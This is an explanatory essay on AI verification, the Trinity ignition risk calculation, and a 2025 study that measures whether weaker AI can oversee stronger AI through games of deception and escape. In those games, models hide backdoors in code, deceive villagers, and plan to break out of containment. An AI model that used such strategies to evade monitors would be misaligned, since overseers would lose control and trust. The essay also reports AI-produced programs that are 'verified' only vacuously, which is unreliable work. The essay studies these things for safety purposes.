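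Tegmark also said that AI's success at verifying existing programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, on a separate set of 782 Dafny programs. The 68% was the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, while the 96% combined several models, which makes it less suitable for measuring progress over time. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%. This is still a large improvement, since the failure rate fell from 32% to 11%.

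Success also meant only that a program met its specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so in roughly a quarter of these solutions the AI had solved a different task from the one intended. The tasks were also small, typically needing fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often.

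Harder tasks produced lower scores. *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark of classical algorithms published in February 2026, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43% of its tasks in Dafny and 12% in both Verus and Lean, even with eight rounds of repairs. Models did reasonably well on sorting and basic data structures but struggled with algorithms for networks of connected points. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these scores are probably out of date, but they show that the 82% depended heavily on which tasks were in the benchmark.

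### Verifying Signal

In the same talk, Tegmark said his team was also verifying Signal, which would become "the first ever formally verified messaging app". In April 2026, the work became a public project called Signal Shot. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the nonprofit that develops Lean announced that they would verify both the Signal protocol and the Rust code that implements it. The protocol is the sequence of messages and calculations that two phones use to agree on keys and encrypt a conversation.

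The plan that Tegmark (2026) presented in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* begins with two groups working in parallel. One proves that the protocol is secure as a mathematical design, and the other proves that individual functions in the code do what they should. Later stages connect the two sets of proofs and cover the management of whole conversations. People write the specifications, AI agents write many of the proofs, and Lean checks them. People then check that the proofs are readable enough to maintain.

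One of the project's examples comes from curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library that Signal uses. The library works with numbers too long for a processor to handle at once, so it splits each into five 64-bit parts. Programmers optimised the code for speed, which makes mistakes hard to see. The specification for one function requires its output to leave the same remainder as its input when divided by a fixed prime. It also sets upper limits on each of the five parts and on the number as a whole. An expert can judge whether these conditions are right without following the code.

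On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a much larger result. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved key security properties of libsignal, the standard implementation of the Signal protocol. A person guided one agent in writing the specifications, and other agents then looked for proofs without help. Lean accepted a proof only if it established the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof.

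The properties they proved include forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a phone's current keys still can't decrypt earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that a conversation becomes secure again after a break-in, once the phones have exchanged new keys. The proofs apply to the machine instructions that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced those instructions.

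The work took four weeks, according to a *Wired* report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. The seL4 team had needed about 20 person-years to prove 8,700 lines of C correct. The comparison is rough because the projects proved different things, but it strongly supports the 2023 forecast. The agents found no new flaws in the parts of Signal they examined. When the researchers ran the system on older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and the proofs failed. This test was important because a specification too weak to exclude the old bugs would have let the faulty versions pass.

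EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the agents verified a small test program for one-to-one conversations. They have not yet verified a messaging app. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026) says the proofs leave out group chats, Signal's servers and the generation of keys, and reports that no independent reproduction had been found by 14 November. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proofs also leave out the Android and iPhone apps and attacks that extract secrets from side effects such as timing. A bug in the Android app could therefore expose messages without contradicting any of the 6.5 million lines.

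### When finding the proof is no longer the hard part

Mathematics olympiads provide further evidence, besides Signal, that AI has become good at finding proofs. In 2025 a system called Seed-Prover proved 78.1% of a set of past olympiad problems, according to Bursuc and colleagues. Together with a program for geometry, it solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

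Most proofs about everyday software need less ingenuity than an olympiad problem, and the Signal proofs show that AI can also handle very long proofs. For programs with a clear specification, finding a proof is probably no longer the main obstacle. But a new program's specification may have had only one reader, so it may lack the scrutiny that generations of mathematicians have given the standard definitions used in olympiad problems.

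In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that a program can be "verified" without any proof that it returns the right answer. They rebuilt a published system in which an AI writes Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it on a standard set of programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked only that they would finish without certain errors. The system included examples of correct answers, but Dafny assumed these instead of proving them. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification.

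The researchers then tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. In one of their examples, the specification for finding the largest number in a list accepts any answer that isn't negative, so a program may return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues recommend checking specifications by turning them into programs and confirming that they reject wrong answers. This would catch the error above only if somebody thinks of a suitable wrong answer to try.

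Existing software is also difficult to prove correct, since most of it is old, large and not written for that purpose. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reported in *Why Lean?* (2026) that AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved the new version correct. That proof does not protect anyone who keeps using the original. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes another approach, in which engineers write new cryptographic code in Rust and AI agents help to prove that it matches the published standards. DeepMind's work on Signal went furthest in addressing the problem of existing software because it left the code unchanged.

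A large program also needs a complete set of proofs. *Vero* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build whole verified code repositories, gives no credit for partial success. If an agent proves that a program meets 49 of 50 requirements, the program may violate the last one, or the agent may only have failed to prove it. Programmers may also have to repair the proofs each time they change the code. According to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, Signal already runs automatic checks on part of its code to flag any change that breaks a property engineers had proved.

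People also have to trust the tools. Lean has a small core that checks proofs, and several independent programs can check the same proof, so an undetected error in the checker is unlikely. Errors are more plausible elsewhere, such as in Aeneas, the tool that Signal Shot and Microsoft both use to translate Rust into Lean. If Aeneas mistranslated a function, Lean could correctly accept a proof that doesn't apply to the actual Rust program. DeepMind avoided this risk by working with the machine instructions, but its proofs depend on a mathematical description of how an Arm processor carries out those instructions.

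That description and the specifications come to about 26,000 lines, all of which people have to trust, so Tegmark's 300-line proof checker is only a small part of what somebody has to read. A team of experts can still review 26,000 lines, which would be impossible with 6.5 million.

### From verified programs to what a large model knows

Signal's developers had already written its code, and cryptographers had defined what it should achieve. Tegmark and Omohundro also want verified programs to take over the work of large neural networks, and critics doubt this step most.

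Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code. In 2025 he gave the example of Yoshua Bengio working out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask Bengio to write the method down as a program and then verify it, Tegmark said, rather than put him on board to steer. Rocket flight suits this approach because engineers know the laws of motion and can define a successful docking precisely.

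Translation is a much less favourable example. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves wrote in 2023 that machine-learned translators outperform anything people know how to code. Many people translate superbly, and some of them can program, but none has turned that skill into a program that competes with a neural network.

A more intelligent AI might succeed. The program's length need not prevent this, given how much proof AI wrote for Signal. But a verified translator also needs a specification, and nobody has a formal definition of a good translation. Engineers could prove simpler things, such as that the translator never opens a network connection. They could do that without extracting any knowledge, by running the original neural network inside a verified container that blocks all connections. Extraction would be most useful for guarantees about what the translator writes, such as that it never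 deliberately misleads a reader, but those are the hardest to specify.

Researchers could test the conjecture by asking increasingly capable models to write ordinary programs, with no neural network inside, that do what the models do. They could then measure how much of each model's performance its program keeps. Michaud and colleagues made a related measurement, but they used a separate procedure to extract the programs, and their networks were far too small to explain their own workings.

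Even if the conjecture is true, the amount of knowledge that can't be exported from networks could keep growing. Suppose one model has 100 units of knowledge and can export 20% of it, and a later model has 1,000 units and can export 50%. The exportable part has grown from 20 units to 500, but the rest has also grown, from 80 units to 500. The rest shrinks only if the fraction that can't be exported falls by a larger factor than total knowledge grows.

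### Would verified AI be competitive?

A developer who must prove everything can use only the exported part of the knowledge available to anyone who runs the original network. This is the main reason Hatfield-Dodds and others expect AI limited to proved code or actions to lose to AI without such limits.

The objection that verified software performs worse does not apply to software like Signal. DeepMind proved properties of the existing code, so users give up no speed or features. The objection is much stronger for the skills of large neural networks, because nobody has built a verified program that can hold a conversation as well as a language model. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss in performance, but that requires verified software that can replicate what a network does, which critics doubt is possible.

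Developers could instead keep the network and require a proof for each action it proposes. The network would keep all its knowledge, but it would have to wait for proofs and would sometimes fail to find one for a safe action. Suppose a job takes 100 safe actions and the AI can prove 99% of safe actions safe. If failures are independent, it will finish the job without a refusal only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It could often find another way to do the job, but a competitor without the proof requirement would not need to.

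Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to impose the same rule on everyone. They compare it to drug approval in the United States, where a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe before selling it. Every company bears the cost of clinical trials, so none loses customers to a rival that skips them, and the rule gives the industry a reason to invest in safety research. A similar rule for AI would make companies spend heavily on finding proofs. Tegmark added in 2025 that if people took their time, they could use controllable tools to achieve much of what they want from AI, including a cure for cancer.

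This is a good answer if the rule covers every country with powerful chips. Gaps in coverage matter less for drug regulation, because a company that skips trials abroad still can't sell the drug to Americans. A company that ran unproved AI abroad could use it to design a better chip or trade on foreign stock markets, and profit without bringing the AI into a country that had the rule.

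## What did physicists calculate before the Trinity test?

Tegmark's second proposal, that companies should calculate the Compton constant before they build superintelligence, follows a precedent from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it couldn't. The famous probability of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine feature and does not appear in their surviving calculation.

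### Could a bomb ignite the air?

*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and later won a Nobel Prize for his work on fusion in stars. Bethe recalled that the worry about igniting the atmosphere began in Berkeley in 1942, when Edward Teller was exploring a hydrogen bomb. In such a bomb, the heat of an atomic explosion would make light nuclei fuse, and Teller asked whether the same heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Robert Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski and others later made more thorough calculations.

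Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so two normally fuse only if they collide at enormous speed, which requires extreme heat. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse into magnesium and helium, they release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times as much energy as a typical chemical reaction between two molecules. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world.

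But very hot air also loses energy. Its electrons come loose from their atoms and give off radiation whenever they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. Fusion can spread only if it releases energy faster than the electrons radiate it away.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared these two rates in a report dated August 1946, which remained secret until 1973. They wrote it a year after Trinity, so it may not match the wartime calculations exactly. Where they were unsure, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that every collision with enough energy to overcome the repulsion led to fusion. They also assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV, and that all of this energy first heated nuclei, where it could do most to keep the reaction going.

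Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the three physicists called the safety factor, was very large at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 slightly above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees. At that temperature, the air would lose 160 units of energy for every 100 that fusion released, so it would cool down. The physicists found the low figure disquieting. Later measurements suggest that nitrogen nuclei fuse at most half as often as the physicists had assumed, which would raise the minimum to at least 3.2.

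No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature anyway. The helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air before losing their energy, so a much smaller ball of hot air would lose most of that energy to the cold air around it. Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 116 billion degrees would take about 10²⁰ joules, roughly a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion. The report estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air, so the Trinity bomb was about a hundred million times too small.

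In a large enough fireball, particles of light would also have collided with hot electrons and carried off some of their energy as they escaped. This is a form of Compton scattering, which Arthur Compton had discovered in the 1920s. The report concluded that this energy loss would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with bombs larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

Bethe (1946) gave the public a much larger safety margin. He put the temperature of air or water around a bomb at about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would release energy at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace the energy lost as radiation. The safety factor of 1.6 is much smaller because it applies to air thousands of times hotter than the centre of a star and assumes that nuclei fuse at every sufficiently energetic collision.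 Bethe's figure describes conditions much closer to those a bomb could create.

### How sure were they?

Konopinski and his colleagues were less confident at the end of their secret report than in its summary. They wrote that the reaction might keep going in some more complicated way they had not analysed. They also warned that even if the reaction died out within a few hundred metres, shock and radioactive contamination could cause a worldwide catastrophe. They considered further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

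Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make Trinity sound riskier. At the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was so surprised by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

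Physicists have repeated the calculation several times. In 1951 Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to redo it from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory checked again in 1975, after a radiation physicist, Horace Dudley, revived the fear in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. By then, other researchers had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse near the energy needed to overcome their repulsion. The laboratory's director, Batzel (1975), reported in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that the laboratory had simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, assuming reaction rates far higher than those measured. The reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy, and Batzel called ignition "completely impossible".

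### Three in a million

None of these calculations produced a probability of ignition. The figure of three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly* in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as writing that Compton would not proceed if the chances of vaporising the earth were "more than approximately three in one million". She added that "calculation proved the figures slightly less". Three in a million was therefore the limit Compton would accept, and Buck did not give the calculated figure.

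The number differs in later versions. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give the estimate as less than 3 × 10⁻⁵ (three in a hundred thousand), which is ten times Buck's figure. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives it as "slightly less" than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure, and Horgan makes the same change. Buck's figure is the one to use for what Compton reportedly said, although it is poor evidence of the actual danger.

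Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability. When Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as Inside Science reports. In the 1991 interview, Bethe said that Compton had not seen his or Konopinski's calculations. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked Bethe about the number in 2000, as he describes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

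Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, since the 1946 report contains no estimate of the risk and no basis for deriving one. But he thinks Compton probably did state the figure, because Buck had described Compton as gambling with the survival of humanity and, as far as Kent knows, Compton never tried to correct her.

Teller's account differs slightly from Bethe's. In an interview for the oral history archive Web of Stories, Teller said that later work had raised the physicists' assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions", or to no risk at all. He cited no calculation of either number, so he was probably describing how confident they felt. In a comment that Horgan prints, the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much concern there had been in 1945. Bethe called the idea "absolute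 nonsense" in 1991, but in 1946 he had described public concern about it as "very well taken".

Whatever its origin, three in a million would be a very high risk to accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it means nearly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kent compared the risks of particle-collider experiments with established limits on radiation hazards and argued that, to be consistent with those limits, the risk of a global catastrophe should be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Compton's reported limit is billions of times higher, though a wartime government might accept more risk than Kent's limit allows.

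### The chance that the calculation is wrong

In early 1946, before the US Navy's planned underwater bomb test, the physicist Percy Bridgman raised a different kind of worry. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen so far into new territory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

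P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

A safety report provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The second term resembles δ in guaranteed safe AI, the chance that the world model fails, but it counts only failures that end in catastrophe. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

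One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Tegmark himself helped find a flaw in an important safety argument. Physicists had defended the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State partly by pointing out that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. In 2005 Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, but the collider had already been running for five years.

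Nuclear weapons designers seriously underestimated the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which exploded in March 1954 with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers, at Los Alamos, understood the underlying theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

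A similar mistake in the Trinity calculation could have wiped out the safety factor of 1.6, but it would not have made up for a bomb a hundred million times too small. The chance of catastrophe after a mistake, P(X|¬A), therefore depends on how large the mistake would have to be. For Trinity it would have had to be enormous, so using one in a thousand for this term, as in the example, would probably overstate the danger considerably.

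A flawed argument could just as easily overstate a risk of 50% as understate it, but if it puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be far higher and only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can rule out its own failure, but they point out that independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand when both are flawed, the second term falls to one in a billion.

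The physicists had some evidence of this kind. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, at higher temperatures than a bomb could produce in its surroundings, and have burned for billions of years without exploding. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperature inside stars also rely on theory.

Bethe was right that the physics gave no probability of ignition. But an argument that ignition is impossible shows only that its probability is zero if the argument is correct, and people can still ask how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake. Bethe came close to granting this in 1946, when he wrote that some scientists might see a remote chance of an error in their theories.

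### Why physicists could calculate the danger

Physicists already understood the physics behind the Trinity question. Bethe explained that nuclei in air or water heated by a bomb have less energy than the particles physicists normally used in laboratories. He would have been cautious about extrapolating to higher energies, where new phenomena might appear, but experiments had repeatedly confirmed the theory at lower energies.

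The answer also depended on a few quantities that physicists could measure or calculate, such as the energy of the bomb, the energy released by each fusion and the rate at which hot electrons radiate. The main unknown in 1946 was how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Konopinski and his colleagues could assume a worst case, because nuclei can't fuse more often than they collide. Bethe also considered whether the nuclei might react unusually strongly at a particular energy. Even with the strongest such effect that theory allows, the result was many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

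The air also contains limited fuel. Batzel calculated that even if all the nitrogen in a region fused, the hot gas and its radiation would settle below about 17 million degrees, with more than 99% of the energy in the radiation. That is far too cool for nitrogen to keep fusing at an appreciable rate.

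## How did the 2025 study measure whether weaker AI can oversee stronger AI?

Engels and colleagues had language models of different ability play games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. From the results, they estimated how often a weaker AI would succeed in overseeing a stronger one. They began with experiments because nobody has a tested theory of AI behaviour, comparable to the theory of nuclei that let physicists calculate whether nitrogen would burn.

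Engels and colleagues wanted to measure oversight numerically because other dangerous technologies have numerical safety limits. According to them, the United States requires civilian aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour, and nuclear reactors to keep the risk of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Earlier arguments for using AI to oversee AI had mostly been qualitative. They presented their work in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

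### Two scores for every model

In each game, the overseeing AI is the Guard and the AI that tries to defeat oversight is Houdini, named after the escape artist. Both have Elo scores, a type of rating from chess in which the difference between two players' scores predicts who wins. If E_G is the Guard's score and E_H is Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

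If the scores are equal, the exponent is 0 and the Guard's chance of winning is one half. If Houdini leads by 400 points, the exponent is 1 and the Guard wins one game in 11, or 9.1%. If the Guard leads by 400, it wins ten games in 11. The chance depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change it.

Each model has two scores in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, since a model that is good at deceiving may be poor at detecting deception. The researchers had the models play each other many times in both roles, then chose the scores whose predicted win rates best matched the observed ones. With 14 models in each role, 28 scores have to account for 196 win rates. The scores therefore can't capture special match-ups, such as a usually weak Guard that is good at detecting one particular Houdini's deception.

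A similar simplification has worked well in a smaller game. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) uses a three-player version of the party game Mafia and gives each of ten models one score for deceiving, one for detecting lies and one for sharing what it knows. These 30 scores yield predictions for all 1,000 possible line-ups. In a test of 140 configurations, the predictions had 76.6% less squared error than a random baseline.

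To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Their weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 1,103, and their strongest, a version of ChatGPT-4o, scored 1,377. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer ChatGPT-4o's answer about 83% of the time. The researchers concede that these scores are an imperfect measure of intelligence. The models' scores also span only 274 points, while the study's best-known results are for a gap of 400.

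### Flat, rising, then flat again

Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. At first, extra ability doesn't help. A toddler who can't make legal moves in chess loses every game, and so does a slightly brighter one. Once players understand the rules, extra ability makes them better. In some games, they eventually play perfectly and can't improve further. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

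Let g be a model's general score, and let g₁ and g₂ be the scores at which improvement starts and stops. The model's Elo score at the game is then

E(g) = a + m × [max(0, g − g₁) − max(0, g − g₂)]

Below g₁ both terms in the brackets are zero, so the score stays at its lowest value, a. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds m points of skill. Above g₂ both terms grow at the same rate, so the score stays at a + m(g₂ − g₁). Engels and colleagues call this curve a double ReLU, after a function common in neural networks.

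The models tested in a game may all fall on one part of the curve. The researchers therefore compared a straight line, a line with a plateau at either end and the full curve, using a standard formula called the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2(k − ln L)

Here k is the number of quantities the fit can adjust, and L is the probability of the data under the best fit. The preferred model is the one with the lowest result. A plateau adds one adjustable quantity, so it has to make the data at least 2.7 times as probable to be worth including.

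They first tried the method on Counting-to-21. Two players take turns continuing a count that starts at 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending each turn on 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. The models played by writing short programs that chose the next move. All three stages appeared in the results, as the weakest models could not play, scores rose with ability among the middle ones, and scores levelled off among the strongest. The strongest models scored higher when playing first than when playing second, as the winning strategy would suggest.

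This is a good check on the shape of the curve, although Counting-to-21 is unusually simple. People can work out its perfect strategy in a few minutes, so they know that skill at the game must level off, but nobody knows whether skill at deception levels off, or where.

General ability also matters much more in some games than in others. In *SocialGym* (2026), which rates ten models on many kinds of games, the stronger models pulled ahead when players had hidden roles, as in Mafia. But in negotiation, nine of the ten were within 27 Elo points of one another, and in simple games defined by a table of payoffs, a small Gemma model came second while a larger one came last. Engels and colleagues were therefore right to fit a separate curve for each game, since a curve from one game is a poor guide to another.

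### The four games

In Mafia, the Guard plays five villagers and Houdini plays one secret Mafia member. Each night Houdini eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out Houdini, and Houdini wins if it survives until only one villager is left. Both sides played better as their general ability grew, but the villagers improved faster.

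In Debate, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the judge, who plays the Guard, wins by choosing the correct one. Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four existing collections, covering common misconceptions, yes-or-no questions, long articles and logical deduction. When a question was about an article, the judge could not read the article. More capable judges chose correctly more often, but more capable debaters were no better at getting a false answer accepted.

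The debaters' result is not very surprising, because both debaters are Houdinis, and a more capable model also argues better for the truth. In the other games, all of Houdini's ability works against the Guard.

In Backdoor Code, Houdini alters a working program so that it gives a wrong answer in some rare case but still passes the usual tests. The Guard reviews the program five times, and the majority verdict decides the result. If Houdini fails to produce a working fault in five attempts, the Guard wins. The researchers used 225 programs that solve competition problems. At the abilities they tested, models scored higher as Guards than as Houdinis. But Houdini's skill rose faster, so a future model could be better at hiding faults than at finding them.

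More able models produced more faults that worked, but the Guard was just as likely to catch a working fault from a strong model as from a weak one. Houdini therefore improved through better programming rather than better concealment. This makes the trend less worrying, and the improvement should slow down once models can do the programming almost every time.

Wargames is set in 2028 at a fictional company called OpenMind. The company's AI, Houdini, tries to break out of containment, and a monitor, the Guard, tries to stop it. Each side submits five actions a month for five months. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and decides who wins. Models with greater general ability were better at both roles, but skill as Houdini rose more slowly and less regularly than skill as the Guard.

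The players in Wargames only write plans for escape or containment. The narrator is instructed to reward specific plans and reject vague ones, so the scores partly measure how well a model can write a plan that convinces Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also one of the players. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that planning an escape or a containment strategy differs significantly from carrying it out.

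They also list several limitations that apply to all four games. The settings are simplified, and the models deceived because they were instructed to. Training models to deceive would have been more realistic, but many of the models belong to companies that don't let outsiders retrain them. *Did you lie?* (2026) suggests that this limitation matters. One of the lie detectors it describes had a balanced accuracy of 85% when models deceived on instruction, but it did worse with a model that researchers had trained to deceive, and the evidence pointed to the training as the cause.

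### Dividing the gap into steps

A person or a weak AI may have little chance of overseeing a superintelligence directly. Nested scalable oversight divides the capability gap into smaller steps. For example, a trusted AI with a general score of 1,300 might oversee one with 1,500, which would then be trusted to oversee one with 1,700.

Let D be the general gap, the difference in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini. Let d be the domain gap, Houdini's lead over that Guard in Elo score at the game itself. Suppose both slopes are 1, so that a point of general ability adds a point of skill in either role. If the chain has n equal steps, each Houdini is only D/n points more able than its Guard, instead of D. This reduces its lead at the game by D − D/n, so at every step Houdini leads by

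d − D + D/n

A negative number means that the Guard leads. Engels and colleagues assume that one failure breaks the chain, so all n steps must succeed. They multiply the n equal probabilities together:

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((d − D + D/n)/400))]^n

The best number of steps depends on how much the game favours the Guard. The table gives the results for two games, both with a general gap of 400.

| Steps | Domain gap 400: each step | Domain gap 400: whole chain | Domain gap 0: each step | Domain gap 0: whole chain |
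|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 3.2% | 82.3% | 55.7% |

When the domain gap is 400, a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched. With two steps, each Houdini leads by 200 points, and the Guard's chance at each step rises from 9.1% to 24.0%. But the Guard has to succeed at both steps, and the chance of that is 24.0% of 24.0%, or 5.8%. Smaller steps don't solve the problem, because the Guard's chance at each one stays below 50% however small they are, and every added step makes the chain less likely to succeed.

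When the domain gap is 0, the first Guard is as good at the game as the final Houdini, although Houdini has 400 more points of general ability. A Guard therefore has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. With two steps, the Guard leads by 200 points at each step and wins 76.0% of the time, so the chain succeeds 57.7% of the time. A third step raises the chance of winning each step to 82.3%, but the chain's overall chance falls because one more step can fail. With ten steps, the chain would succeed about 31% of the time.

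At a general gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only if the Guard's advantage at equal ability is more than about 174 points. Longer chains help when the gap is wider and the game strongly favours the Guard. Engels and colleagues show that, as that advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the general gap. For a gap of 1,500 points this is 8.6, and the best whole number is nine. Nine steps would then fail about one 240th as often as a single step.

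Counterintuitively, a larger general gap makes oversight easier if the domain gap stays fixed. With a domain gap of 0, raising the general gap from 400 to 800 increases the best success rate from 57.7% to about 88%, using five steps. A Houdini that needs 800 extra points of general ability to match the Guard must be very bad at the game. The less able Houdinis in the intermediate steps are even worse, so the Guards beat them easily. In a real game, however, people can't hold the domain gap fixed. A more able Houdini usually plays better, so the chance of success generally falls.

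Multiplying the probabilities assumes the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, and warn that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors worse or better. If two steps each succeed 76% of the time, the chain could succeed from 52% of the time, if the failures never happen in the same cases, to 76%, if they always do.

The games don't test everything the chain requires. After a successful step, Houdini becomes the next trusted Guard. But when villagers vote out a liar or a monitor blocks an escape, that doesn't make the losing player honest or change what it will do next. People would still need a way to make Houdini a trustworthy overseer.

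### The results at a gap of 400

To apply the theory to their four games, Engels and colleagues extended the lines they had fitted and chose the best number of steps. Engels and colleagues report these success rates for a general gap of 400:

| Game | Guard's skill as ability grows | Houdini's skill as ability grows | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Roughly constant | 51.7% |
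| Mafia | Rises faster than Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises | Rises faster than the Guard's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises faster than Houdini's | Rises | 9.4% |

These success rates are calculated rather than measured directly, since the models were at most 274 points apart. The calculation assumes that skill keeps rising in a straight line. The success rates fall further at wider gaps.

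Debate looks much better than the other games mainly because a judge who picks a side at random is right about 50% of the time. Debate's 51.7% is less than two percentage points above that. As the gap widens, the estimate for Debate settles at about 50%.

Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the other games, but this seems wrong for Mafia. If the group eliminated a random survivor each day, the villagers would get two chances to remove Houdini before it won, and they would succeed in 37.5% of games that begin with a day and 46.7% of games that begin with a night. A success rate of 13.5% would therefore mean that Houdini misleads the villagers so badly that they would do better choosing at random. Alternatively, the villagers' skill may level off before it gets that low, in which case the straight line exaggerates the danger.

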